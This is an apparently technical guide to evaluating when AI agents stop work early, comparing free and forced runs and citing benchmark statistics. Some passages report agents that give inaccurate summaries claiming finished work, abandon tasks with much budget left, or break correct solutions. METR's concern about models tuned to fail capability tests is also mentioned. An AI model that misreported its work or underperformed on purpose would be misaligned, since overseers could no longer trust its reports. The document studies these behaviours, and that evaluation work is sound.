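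Inspect's `on_continue` function can run a check like this. The function should call the second model only when the agent has made no tool call, then return `False` to end the run or a message to continue it. The agent's score will then depend on both models. If the evaluator upgrades the second model between two tests, the score may rise because the new model recognises more unfinished work, even though the agent hasn't changed. Keeping the second model and its prompt fixed avoids this. Evaluators can also save the second model's decisions and check them against human labels, as they would with any other judge.

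## Measuring persistence when the model is free to stop

A single free run shows little, because the same model may fix `parse_date` on one attempt and stop early on the next. To measure unprompted persistence, an evaluator needs many runs under the same conditions and a record of how each one ended and at which step.

### Setting up the runs

In each run, the tool-choice setting stays on `auto`, and no continuation message or second model restarts the agent after it stops. Every model gets the same tasks, tools and instructions. The instructions say that nobody will answer questions, because a model might otherwise reasonably stop to wait for a user.

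A run is less free when the agent has to confirm that it wants to stop. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on long business tasks, such as reconciling accounts or publishing reviewed documents. When an agent submitted a final answer, the harness asked whether it was sure, and the task ended only if the agent submitted again. Some agents may have kept working instead, so the results probably understate how often these models would stop without the check.

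The budget should be generous enough that the model usually ends the run itself. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test of long command-line tasks, 518 of the 660 unresolved runs ended because a 90-minute limit expired while the agent was still working. Those runs show that the agents could keep going for 90 minutes, but not how much longer they would have continued. By contrast, in *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still undone, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. These figures can't show which benchmark's models are more persistent, because a tighter limit leaves less time in which to stop early.

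Liu and colleagues avoid a fixed limit by basing each task's allowance on a known solution. A rule-based program first completes the task with the same tools. If it makes R calls in total, of which A carry out business operations and the rest look things up, the agent may make

B = R + A/2

calls, rounded up. The allowance therefore grows with the task, and only 169 of the 5,250 runs failed by using it up.

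The choice of limit also affects which models get more steps. A time limit gives slower models fewer steps, and a token limit gives fewer to models that reason at length. A limit on tool calls is simplest for comparing when models stop, with time and token limits set high enough that runs rarely reach them. The evaluator should tell every model about the budget in the same words, or tell none of them, because knowing the budget can change when a model stops.

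### Labelling each ending

Six labels cover the ways a run can end, apart from software faults, which the evaluator should count separately and rerun.

| Label | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | An outside check shows that the task is done | The tests pass and the model reports the fix |
| Premature stop | The task is unfinished and the model could still do something useful | "I will now run the tests", then nothing |
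| Justified stop | The task is unfinished, but the model has no useful and permitted action left | The model reports that `dates.py` is read-only |
| Question | The model needs something that only the user can supply | The model asks which of two conflicting date formats to accept |
| Refusal | The model declines to do the task | The model won't edit code that a notice in the file says to leave alone |
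| Limit reached | The harness ends the run at a limit | The model is still reading files at the last permitted step |

Coders should look at the result of the outside check before reading the model's closing message, because the message can be wrong. In *BABA-Bench*, 233 of the 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed the work was complete came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome. If the model writes "The leap-year bug is fixed" and leaves the file broken, the run is a premature stop, since the model could still have run the tests. It also helps to note whether the model claimed to be done, announced a call or admitted that work remained, because these stops may need different remedies.

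It also helps to record whether the task was already done when a run reached its limit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, scores the state of the environment separately from the agent's report. Only the agent can report that it is done, so it may complete the task, fail to report it and use up its remaining steps. Without separate scores, this run would look like one in which the agent had not finished the task.

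Coders will probably disagree most about whether a stop was premature or justified. A known solution shows that the task was possible at the start, but the agent may have made it impossible, for example by deleting a file it needed. One workable rule is that a coder who labels a stop premature must name an action the agent could have taken next and say how it could have helped. If the coder can't name one, the stop counts as justified.

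The same rule separates necessary questions from avoidable ones. If the model asks where the tests are when it could have found out by listing the files, it had a useful action left, so the question counts as a premature stop.

### The chance of stopping at each step

The simplest measure is the share of runs that end in a premature stop. This share tends to rise as tasks get longer, as does the share of runs with an unmade call.

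To account for length, an evaluator can calculate the chance of a premature stop at each step:

h(t) = premature stops at step t / runs still going at the start of step t.

If this chance is the same at every step and nothing else ends the runs, the share still going after n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. With a 2% chance per step, this gives

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% after 10 steps, and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% after 50 steps.

Half of the runs will have stopped by step 35.

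In practice, the chance of stopping is unlikely to be constant. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of stopping at each step on half of the tasks and never stops early on the other half. The overall chance at the first step is 2%, as before. But after 50 steps, 56% of the runs are still going, compared with 36% if the chance had stayed at 2%, because most of the runs that could stop early have already done so. Extrapolating from the first few steps would therefore predict far too many stops. It is safer to measure runs as long as the ones of interest, and to report the chance separately for early and late steps and for different kinds of task.

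Models may also tend to stop at natural breaks in the work. The qwen3.7-max run in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, for instance, ended just after the model completed the first stage of its research task. If this is common, the chance of stopping after each stage will be more informative than the chance at each step.

Another difficulty is that some events happen only in runs that last long enough. In *SkillHorizon*, the harness replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary when the input reached about 200,000 tokens. Across comparable groups of runs, those with at least one summary completed 71.3% of their goals on average, while those with none completed 37.0%. Liu and colleagues point out that the runs without a summary include many of the early stops, because an agent that gives up after a few calls never reaches the point where it would get one. The difference therefore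 doesn't show that summaries help. A fairer comparison would include only runs still going at a given step and measure what happened afterwards.

### Counting runs that finish

Most runs should end because the model finishes, and the calculation has to allow for this. Here is an invented set of 20 runs:

| Step | Runs still going | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2 stop prematurely |
| 8 | 18 | 3 finish |
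| 12 | 15 | 3 stop prematurely |

Five of the 20 runs (25%) have stopped prematurely by the end of step 12. Adding up the steps gives the same total. 10% of the runs stop prematurely at step 5, and a fifth of the 75% still going at step 12 stop there, which adds 15%.

An evaluator who uses standard software for survival analysis may get 28% instead. Medical researchers use this kind of analysis when some patients leave a study before it ends. The usual method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, treats a patient who leaves as unobserved from then on. If the evaluator enters the three finished runs in the same way, the share that avoids a premature stop is

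(18/20) × (12/15) = 72%,

which leaves 28%.

The extra three percentage points arise because the method assumes that the three finished runs would have continued and faced the same risk as the other 15, a fifth of which stopped prematurely at step 12. It therefore adds a fifth of three runs, or 0.6 of a run, to the five real premature stops, which gives 5.6 out of 20, or 28%. But a run that has finished its task can't stop prematurely later, so its outcome is already known.

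The error can be much larger when most runs finish. Suppose 90 of 100 runs finish at step 8, and two of the remaining ten stop prematurely at step 12. The true share of runs that stop prematurely is 2%, but treating the finished runs as unobserved gives 20%, because the method applies the behavior of the ten slowest runs to all 100.

Questions, refusals and justified stops also end a run for good, so the evaluator should treat them like finished runs. But when a run reaches a limit, the model might have stopped prematurely at a later step if the harness had let it continue. If the three runs at step 8 had hit a time limit instead of finishing, 28% would be a sensible estimate of the share of runs that would have stopped prematurely by step 12 with no limit. This estimate assumes that the interrupted runs resemble the others. A token limit could easily break that assumption because it cuts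 off the runs in which the model writes most, and the model may be having trouble in those runs.

With only 20 runs, the difference between 25% and 28% is small compared with the sampling error. A 95% interval for five stops in 20 runs extends from about 9% to 49%. More runs will narrow the interval, but they won't correct the error from treating finished runs as unobserved.

### Budget left at the stop

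The step at which a model stops doesn't show how much more it could have done. For this, an evaluator can report the share of the budget left,

(B − U) / B,

where B is the allowance and U is what the model used. A large share left is not a fault if the task is finished, so the figure is useful mainly for runs that ended with work undone.

Liu and colleagues used it to show that early stopping became much more common as tasks grew. They measured task size by the number of tokens exchanged with tools in the known solution, from 64,000 to a million. Among runs that ended with an unsuccessful final answer, they counted as early stops those in which the agent had completed less than a quarter of its goals and had more than half of its allowance left.

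| Task size | Little done and most allowance left, all five models | Median allowance left, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Median allowance left, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 2.4% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| 128,000 | 5.2% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| 256,000 | 15.3% | 44.7% | 14.5% |
| 512,000 | 31.4% | 90.8% | 25.9% |
| 1 million | 54.0% | 96.1% | 53.9% |

The figures in the table are only for unsuccessful final answers. The last figure in the first column would be 36.3% as a share of all runs. The cut-off of half the allowance is arbitrary, but the result doesn't depend much on it. The share on the largest tasks is 58.9% with a cut-off of 40% and 47.5% with a cut-off of 60%.

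Since A can't be larger than R, the allowance is at most one and a half times the number of calls in the known solution. Agents that stopped with more than half their allowance left had therefore made fewer than three quarters as many calls as the known solution. Successful runs typically used slightly more calls than the known solution, so these agents had probably not found a shortcut.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to publish 81 pages and completed 11, using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. It then submitted a final answer, and submitted again when the harness prompted it to confirm. The conversation was too short for the harness to have summarised any of it, so lost context can't explain the stop.

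How often GPT-5.6 Sol gave up on long tasks depended on the harness. Liu and colleagues also ran it on 50 of the finance tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it succeeded on 42, compared with 9 in the main harness. Unsuccessful final answers fell from 38 to 8. Codex had a different tool interface, a different connection to the model and its own way of shortening the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered. It does show that a measurement of persistence applies to a model in a particular harness and may not carry over to another.

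### Stopping because of a mistake

A model can also stop very early because it misunderstands the task. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents millions of items to label, such as pairs of shopping searches and products. Labelling each item with a large model would have used far more than the budget of five million tokens, so the agent had to build a method that used fewer tokens, such as a small program. It could call a tool to declare the task complete and could check its remaining budget at any time.

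In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened the input file and received the first 49 lines, with a warning that the output was incomplete. Despite the warning, it concluded that the file contained only 49 items. It labelled those and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, or about 99% of its budget.

This is a premature stop by the definition in the table of endings, but the model didn't lack persistence in the ordinary sense, because it had finished what it thought was the whole task. Telling it to continue might have made it submit the same 49 answers again, and a better file reader might have helped more. Evaluators should read a sample of premature stops before they try to reduce them.

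Using more of the token budget didn't guarantee a good result either. Sonnet 5 used 4.68 million tokens in one product-attribute run and 1.00 million in another. It did badly in both because it applied a small general-purpose model to the full set without training that model. Of the 60 runs, 39 ended when the agent declared the task complete and 21 hit the token limit. Eight of those 21 had not delivered a complete set of answers.

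Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs without enforcing the limit, although the agents still saw the same budget. Some results improved greatly, with Opus 5's average score for detecting AI-written text rising from 0.713 to 0.929 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But on the shopping task, GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only about half the score it achieved when labelling items one by one. Across all 60 runs, the number that fell clearly short of that one-by-one standard went from 48 to 47. Labelling a run as having reached its limit therefore doesn't show how close it was to success.

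### When another call is not worth making

A model that never stops early can still be a poor agent. Every call takes time and money, and some calls do harm. *Termination Lag* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that a coding agent can write a correct fix partway through a run and lose it in later edits.

Over-continuation is easy to measure when there is an automatic check. The evaluator saves the files after each step, runs the check on every saved copy, and finds the first one that passes. *Termination Lag* uses this method on coding agents and finds that they solve tasks early but keep working afterward. An ideal stopping rule could save at most the calls made after the first passing step.

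Not all of those calls are wasted. In the leap-year task, the file may be correct as soon as the model adds the missing import, but the model has to run the tests to confirm this. An agent that stopped at the first correct version would often be stopping before it had checked that the version worked. A fair count would leave out the calls the model needed to check its work.

When a task is unfinished, the value of another tool call depends on how much it raises the chance of success. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each call deducts 0.05, another call is worth making only if it raises that chance by more than five percentage points. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used these values in one of several experiments in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* on whether agents stop when their tools stop helping.

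The researchers gave models a search tool, up to eight actions, and questions that required facts from two passages. In some runs, the search tool always returned irrelevant passages. In others, it recovered after one to three failures, so giving up at once was not always right. After each result, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The models almost always recognised the failures, calling a broken search tool's results useless in 97–100% of the cases where the researchers recorded a judgment.

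Most of the models kept searching anyway. Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions after labeling five results in a row useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 1 of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right from memory when forced to answer at that point. The original prompt did not mention the limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search was less unreasonable than it looks.

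Zhang and colleagues therefore told the models both of these things and showed them a counter. The three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters now gave more answers, but when the search tool was broken, they mostly waited until the last permitted action to answer. Doubling the stated budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The models made about twice as many tool calls but did not answer more questions correctly.

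These models were responding to the deadline, so an evaluator who counted steps would have wrongly concluded that the larger budget made them twice as persistent. Stating the same budget to every model makes a comparison fair, but the number in the prompt may still affect when they stop. Evaluators can check this with little extra compute by repeating some of the runs with a doubled budget. If the models now stop at the new deadline and their success rate stays the same, the evaluation has mostly measured the effect of the deadline.

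Zhang and colleagues also have a more direct test of whether a model stops because of what it has found. They compare runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, but an earlier one useful).

If the model stops based only on the number of steps taken or left, the two probabilities are equal and Δ is zero. If it is more likely to stop after a longer series of useless results, Δ is positive. With the budget stated, Δ was between −0.10 and −0.20 for the three smaller models, so a buildup of useless results was not why they stopped. A negative Δ can be reasonable, since a model that has already found something useful is in a better position to answer.

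The researchers then changed the harness so that once the model had judged five results in a row useless, it could only give an answer. This raised average success by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the budget no longer changed the stopping point. Such a rule may improve a product, but it should not be used in a free run, because it replaces the model's decision to stop, which is what the evaluator wants to measure.

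The experiments have three limits. They used irrelevant passages, which are easier to recognise than the stale or partial results that real tools return. The rule of five suits search tools that recover after at most three failures, and most of the tests used small models. Without prompting, Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, but it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have made it answer.

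### Stopping when success looks unlikely

A model can forecast whether the whole task is still possible instead of judging the latest result. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested such forecasts with five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, coding tasks and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run without a budget constraint, then replayed it up to each turn and asked the same model either to estimate how much more budget it would need or to declare the task impossible.

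The models were usually too optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run the first time the model forecast "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | Failed runs ended early | False alarms in successful runs, per forecast |
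|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 37% | 2.2% |

The last column gives the false-alarm rate per forecast, and one false alarm is enough to end a run. If Opus 4.7's false alarms were independent, a run that would have succeeded would have about a 20% chance of being ended by mistake over ten forecasts. The measured drop in success was much smaller, probably because many runs were short and the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs. A longer task would give the model more chances to abandon work it would have completed, just as a 2% chance of stopping early at each step adds up over 50 steps.

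Whether the token savings justify the lost successes depends on the task. Losing four successes in 100 may be acceptable when an agent is answering low-stakes search questions, but the method saved almost nothing on those runs because they ended quickly anyway. It saved the most in the warehouse and on the coding tasks. An evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities would probably not accept any lost successes to save tokens.

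Lin and colleagues collected the forecasts from replayed runs, so the models never saw their own forecasts while working. A live agent that had to forecast at every turn might behave differently, as the models in Cheng and colleagues' study did when asked beforehand whether they needed a tool.

### Run length in everyday use

Companies that run agents can see how long the agents work for real users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

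Users may have caused this increase by giving the model more ambitious tasks or becoming more willing to leave it alone, so it doesn't show that the model became nearly twice as persistent. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The measure is also in minutes, so a model that is faster or shares work among subagents will show a shorter time for the same amount of work.

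Anthropic makes several of these points itself and adds that the increase was smooth across model releases, whereas better models alone would have produced a jump at each launch. This is reasonable evidence that something besides the model was changing, though users may have switched to new models gradually, which would also smooth out a jump. The longest times fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday to different kinds of work.

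Interruptions make it harder to estimate persistence from these data. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, but not at random. In 17% of the interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so users cut short some of the turns in which it might have continued for too long. Treating interrupted turns as unobserved from the interruption onward, as with a run that reaches a limit, would ignore this pattern.

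Anthropic also had Claude classify why it stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a request (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and to get approval (11%). Many of these stops would count as questions under the labels for free runs, and some may have been unnecessary. The list has no category for stopping by mistake, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude stopped too early.

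The list suggests that a free run leaves out a user who can answer the model's questions. Claude Code, which had users to answer it, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. To learn how a model will behave in a product with users, a developer could randomly assign two models to similar users of the same version of the product, then compare how the models' runs end, using the same six labels and a seventh for interruptions. Random assignment would keep differences between the users from looking like differences between the models.

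## Comparing and reporting free and forced runs

A model will usually score differently in free runs than in forced runs, meaning runs where a tool call is required or prompted. An evaluator can learn from the difference only if the runs are otherwise the same, and readers can interpret it only if they know how the forcing worked.

### What each score estimates

Free runs estimate how often the model succeeds when it decides for itself when to stop, while forced runs estimate how often it succeeds when the harness removes or discourages stopping. Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 tasks in free runs and 61 in forced runs. Users of a product that lets the model stop will get the lower rate, so the 52 isn't a faulty measurement of a true 61. The evaluator also can't estimate another model's free score by subtracting nine points from its forced score, because that model may rarely stop early.

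Ideally, a comparison of free and forced runs would change only the rule for ending the run. But a continuation message also adds text to the model's context, and a required tool call restricts what the model can write. The score from a forced run therefore reflects both the new rule and the method of enforcing it.

Extra work can break a finished solution, so a forced score may be lower than the best the model could achieve. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied about 6,000 runs of eight open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, using hidden tests to score intermediate versions of the code. If each run had ended once the agent's own tests had passed twice on the same code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate would have risen by 0.9 percentage points, because later changes broke more solutions than they repaired. The success rate of Qwen3.6-27B in the SWE-agent harness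 would have fallen by 2.8 points.

The DeepSeek gain is only about one standard error from zero, so it is weak evidence that stopping helps that model overall. These agents also kept working unprompted, but a message that prolongs a finished run exposes the solution to the same risk.

A forced score can also underestimate what a model can do, because another method of forcing may work better. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) asked two open-weight models to turn known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. A grader checked for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. On 21 of the tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro showed 32.4% of the capabilities in at least one of three runs when each run ended at the first reply without a tool call. It reached 53.3% with continuation messages and with summaries that kept the conversation within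 the model's context limit. It reached 67.0% when the harness also restarted it from a summary after repeated stops and told it to record as unproven any claim that a capability was impossible. Both higher scores came from forced runs with the same limit of 2,000 turns, so 53.3% was not the model's ceiling.

### Running every task both ways

The simplest design is to run every task in full under both the free and forced conditions. The model version, host, instructions, tools and budget stay the same, including whether there is a submit tool. It's best to alternate free and forced runs, because if they're done in separate weeks, the host might change its software in between.

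The totals of 52 and 61 leave out something important, which is how often the two conditions gave different results on the same task. Here is an invented breakdown:

| | Solved when forced | Not solved when forced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved when free | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| Not solved when free | 12 | 36 | 48 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

The difference is (12 − 3) / 100, or 9 percentage points. Only the 15 tasks with different results affect it, and its standard error is

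√(12 + 3 − (12 − 3)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

This gives an approximate 95% interval from 1.6 to 16.4 points. Ignoring the pairing, as if the scores came from two unrelated sets of tasks, would widen the interval to about −4.7 to 22.7 points, which includes zero.

An exact test, known as McNemar's test, asks how surprising the split between 12 and 3 would be if forcing made no difference. Each of the 15 tasks would then be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

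2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 2¹⁵ ≈ 0.035.

So there is fairly good evidence that forcing raised the score, but the gain could be anywhere from under 2 points to over 16.

We can't conclude that forcing helped on 12 particular tasks and hurt on three. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task under either condition, one free run and one forced run will give different results half the time. Several runs per task would better show which tasks forcing affects. The evaluator should then average the runs for each task before calculating the interval, because ten runs of one task provide less information than one run each of ten tasks.

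The two conditions together solved 64 tasks, but this total counts two attempts at each task, so it doesn't show that the model can solve 64% in a single attempt. Two free attempts would probably also have solved more than 52. A fair comparison gives the free condition the same number of attempts.

### Getting both results from one run

Until the first continuation message, the model in a prompted run receives the same input as in a free run with the same instructions and tools. The evaluator can therefore save a copy of the files when the model first replies without a tool call, score that copy, and let the original run continue. The copy's score is the free result, and the score at the end of the run is the forced result. If the model submits without receiving a continuation message, the two results are identical.

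This works only if the instructions don't mention continuation messages, since a model may stop more readily if told it will get another chance. More generally, *Done, But Still Working* requires that the stop rule not affect the agent before the point where it applies, and that the log preserve the state at that point.

Comparing two points in the same run removes much of the random variation. On one set of tasks, Yang, Xue and colleagues estimated that detecting a 2-point change from a stop rule would take 56 tasks this way but nearly 1,200 with separate runs. The advantage varied widely between models and harnesses, and was smallest where the stop rule changed the most results.

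Suppose the 61 successes in the invented example came from prompted runs, and the evaluator saved each run's files when the model first stopped. At that point, 51 of the 100 runs had already succeeded. Overall, 38 runs received at least one message, including some of the 51, because a model that finishes the work but doesn't call the submit tool also receives a message.

In 25 of the 38 runs, the work changed after the first message. Eleven of those runs went from failing to passing and one went from passing to failing, which raises the total number of passing runs from 51 to 61.

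The gain can be written as

r × u × δ = 0.38 × (25/38) × (10/25) = 0.10,

where r is the share of runs that received a message, u is the share of those in which the work then changed, and δ is the number of repairs minus breakages, divided by the number of changed runs. Yang, Xue and colleagues use the same breakdown to explain why one stop rule had different effects on Qwen3.6-27B in two harnesses. The net repair per change was similar, at 0.08 and 0.07, but the code changed later in 40% of the stopped runs in one harness and only 10% in the other.

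The saved copies also help explain the three tasks that the model solved only in free runs. Suppose they show that the model broke a working solution to one task after a continuation message, but had already failed the other two before any message. Then only one of the three tasks is evidence that forcing does damage.

An evaluator can't get a free result from a required-call run in this way, because the setting affects every response from the start.

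### Copying the state at the stop

To isolate the effect of a required call at the moment of stopping, the evaluator can start with free runs and copy their states:

1. Save the conversation, the files and the remaining budget at every step of a free run.
2. When the run stops, score the work as it stands.
3. To test a continuation message, restore the state after the final reply, add the message and let the copy run to the end.
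4. To test a required call, restore the state just before the final reply and request a new response with the setting on. The copy has to start earlier because the setting would have prevented that reply.
5. From the same earlier state, also request a new response with the setting on `auto`.

Resuming the stopped runs with nothing changed matters because model output is partly random, so a model that stopped once may keep working when resumed from the same point. Suppose 40 runs stopped with work undone. The model solves 14 of them when resumed with a required call and 6 when resumed with nothing changed. The required call therefore accounts for 8 of the solved runs, not 14.

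The sample should also include runs that stopped with the work finished. If the evaluator continues only failed runs, forcing can't break finished work, so the result will look better than it would in practice. The copy must also match the original run. Yang, Xue and colleagues checked that their rebuilt runs ended with the recorded code, and 4,009 of 4,012 did, though they note that this doesn't verify every intermediate state. An email the agent has already sent is harder to undo than a file edit.

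*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) used copied states to study a closely related failure, in which a model answers without making a tool call that would settle the question. Each task gave the model a table of five candidates and a rule for choosing one, but left out a value that could change the answer. The instructions said that missing meant unknown, and allowed one call to look the value up. A program tried every possible value for the missing field, so it could detect when an answer went beyond the evidence without knowing whether the answer was correct.

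Qwen3-32B gave 512 first responses, two for each of 256 prompts. It called the tool in 469 and gave an unsupported answer in 33, or about 6%. Bronder restored the exact state after each of the 33 answers and continued from there in three ways, using tool results that differed by a single character.

| What the tool result contained | What Qwen3-32B did |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the answer | Withdrew the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
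| Evidence for the answer | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |
| No information | Kept the answer in 33 of 33 cases |

Because the states were identical, Bronder could attribute the corrections to the evidence rather than to the extra turn. Bronder also found no harm to correct answers in the runs with supporting evidence. With only 33 cases, the true correction rate could still be as low as about 91% (one-sided 95% limit).

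Bronder's program supplied the tool result itself, so the experiment doesn't show that Qwen would have made the call if a message had simply told it to continue. It does suggest a useful control for tests of continuation messages, which is to give some copies an extra turn with no new information or encouragement.

Bronder ran the same schedule of tasks with a version of Gemma 4, which made the tool call in all 512 first responses. This left no unsupported answers to replay, so Bronder treats Gemma's correction rate as undefined rather than zero. Other researchers still need to repeat the study because the tasks were artificial, each model ran in one fixed local setup, and Bronder had not publicly released the raw records.

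In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) compared four ways of deciding when an agent may finish. Each was tested from the same prepared states, half with the task complete and half with it incomplete but recoverable. The main analysis covered 22 artificial tasks with three runs per state. One harness let the agent finish too early in 40 of 66 incomplete cases, but never kept it working when the task was complete. A model that reviewed the full record let the agent finish too early in only 18 incomplete cases, but did not let it finish in 21 of the 66 complete cases.

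Liu's own method, which checks the agent's answer against its tool results, made neither error in any of these cases. But it needs a trusted list of what a complete answer must contain, and many real tasks have no such list. Reporting both kinds of error is useful in other evaluations, because a harness could eliminate early stops just by never letting the agent finish.

### What published comparisons vary

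No published study appears to compare free and forced runs while changing only the continuation rule. Wang and colleagues' two configurations differed in more than the continuation rule, and Liu compared rules for approving an agent's decision to finish, starting from prepared states.

Kang and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of telling an agent to continue after each stop. Across all 41 tasks, the average number of capabilities rose from 3.07 in the free runs to 4.90 in the forced runs for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. But only the forced runs summarised the conversation when it grew too long. Although just one of the 246 free runs ended because its conversation was too long, the summaries could still have helped the forced runs later on, so the whole gain can't be credited to the continuation messages.

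Most of the gain came early in the forced runs. DeepSeek added an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. By then, 41.9% of its turns were replies without a tool call. The number of turns in a forced run is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work the model did. Kang and colleagues call for experiments that start from comparable states. Copying the state at the point where the model stops would make this possible.

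*EdgeBench* (2026) compares several ways to keep agents working for 12 hours. One prevents the agent from exiting early, one has it set a goal and mark it complete only after checking the work, and one repeatedly starts a new session in the same workspace. The gains differed between models and tasks. Because even the basic condition blocks voluntary exits, the study can compare kinds of forcing but can't measure what forcing adds to a free run.

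### When two models gain differently

If forcing helps one model more than another, it can reverse their ranking. Suppose the model from the earlier example is Model A, and a second model stops early less often:

| | Free | Forced | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52 | 61 | 9 |
| Model B | 56 | 57 | 1 |

Model B leads Model A by four points in free runs but trails it by four in forced runs. A developer who will let the model stop on its own might reasonably choose B, while one whose harness sends continuation messages might choose A.

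Before relying on the reversal, the evaluator should check that the models' gains from forcing really differ. Suppose Model B solved three tasks only when forced and two only when free. Model A's gain is then eight points larger than Model B's, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.6 to 16.6 if the two gains are independent. Because the interval includes zero, the results on 100 tasks suggest but don't quite establish that forcing helps A more than B.

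Kang and colleagues' averages show the same pattern. DeepSeek scored slightly higher than MiMo in free runs (3.07 to 3.02), but MiMo scored higher in forced runs (5.39 to 4.90). The free-run scores are too close to establish that the ranking reversed, especially since MiMo's averages come from one run per task and DeepSeek's from three. On the 21 tasks where both models had three runs, MiMo scored higher in both free and forced runs.

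Larger differences between harnesses also change rankings. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models in four harnesses on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and found that the best harness depended on the model. MiniMax scored 18.0 percentage points higher in one harness than in another. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from one benchmark to the next. The harnesses differed in their prompts, tools, memory and stop rules, so these results don't show how much the stop rules contributed.

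In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept two designs for comparing models. Evaluators can run every model in the same published harness, or in several harnesses and report how the rankings change. The first design needs fewer runs, but the ranking applies only to that harness. If the harness sends continuation messages, the evaluator will rank models by their forced scores and may never discover that the free ranking is different. Running each model under both stop rules in one harness is a small version of the second design.

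Comparing one model's free score with another's forced score is worse than comparing two free scores or two forced scores. Kang and colleagues compare 67.0% for MiMo with 58.6% for GPT-5.5. MiMo's runs used their best forcing method and lasted up to 2,000 turns, while GPT-5.5's were prompted and lasted up to 300. They acknowledge that the budgets and methods differed. The figures show that MiMo can reach a high score with forcing and a large turn budget, but they can't show which model is better at these tasks.

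### Matching the score to the claim

Forced runs are best suited to claims about what a model can do. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, recommends measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. It reasons that someone might modify or steal the model, that users might try many approaches, and that a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping the ability.

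METR treats some failures as "spurious", including refusing on ethical grounds, waiting for confirmation, and giving up with plenty of budget left. Evaluators can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The last option is the riskiest, because a model that gave up might have failed anyway.

METR doesn't classify every early stop as spurious. When a model abandons a particular approach too easily, METR calls it a tradeoff, because a fix that helps on one task may waste time on another. It describes its categories as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that the method can overestimate capability if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. Because the corrections apply only to failed runs, they can raise the score but never lower it. This makes sense when looking for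 hidden capability, but the corrected score doesn't estimate the effect of having the harness send a continuation message after every stop.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance after training. The institute says elicitation can improve results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, so skipping it could lead evaluators to seriously underestimate a risk. The protocol asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures and report negative results as well as positive ones. Free runs are a natural baseline for judging forced runs.

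Kang and colleagues' results support this concern. In free runs on the 21 tasks, neither model achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious capability. With their best forcing method, DeepSeek achieved it on 9.5% of the tasks and MiMo on 23.8%. An evaluator who relied on the free runs would have missed this capability. The models' judgments weren't a safe guide either. When DeepSeek declared a capability impossible in prompted runs, it went on to achieve that capability 10.6% of the time.

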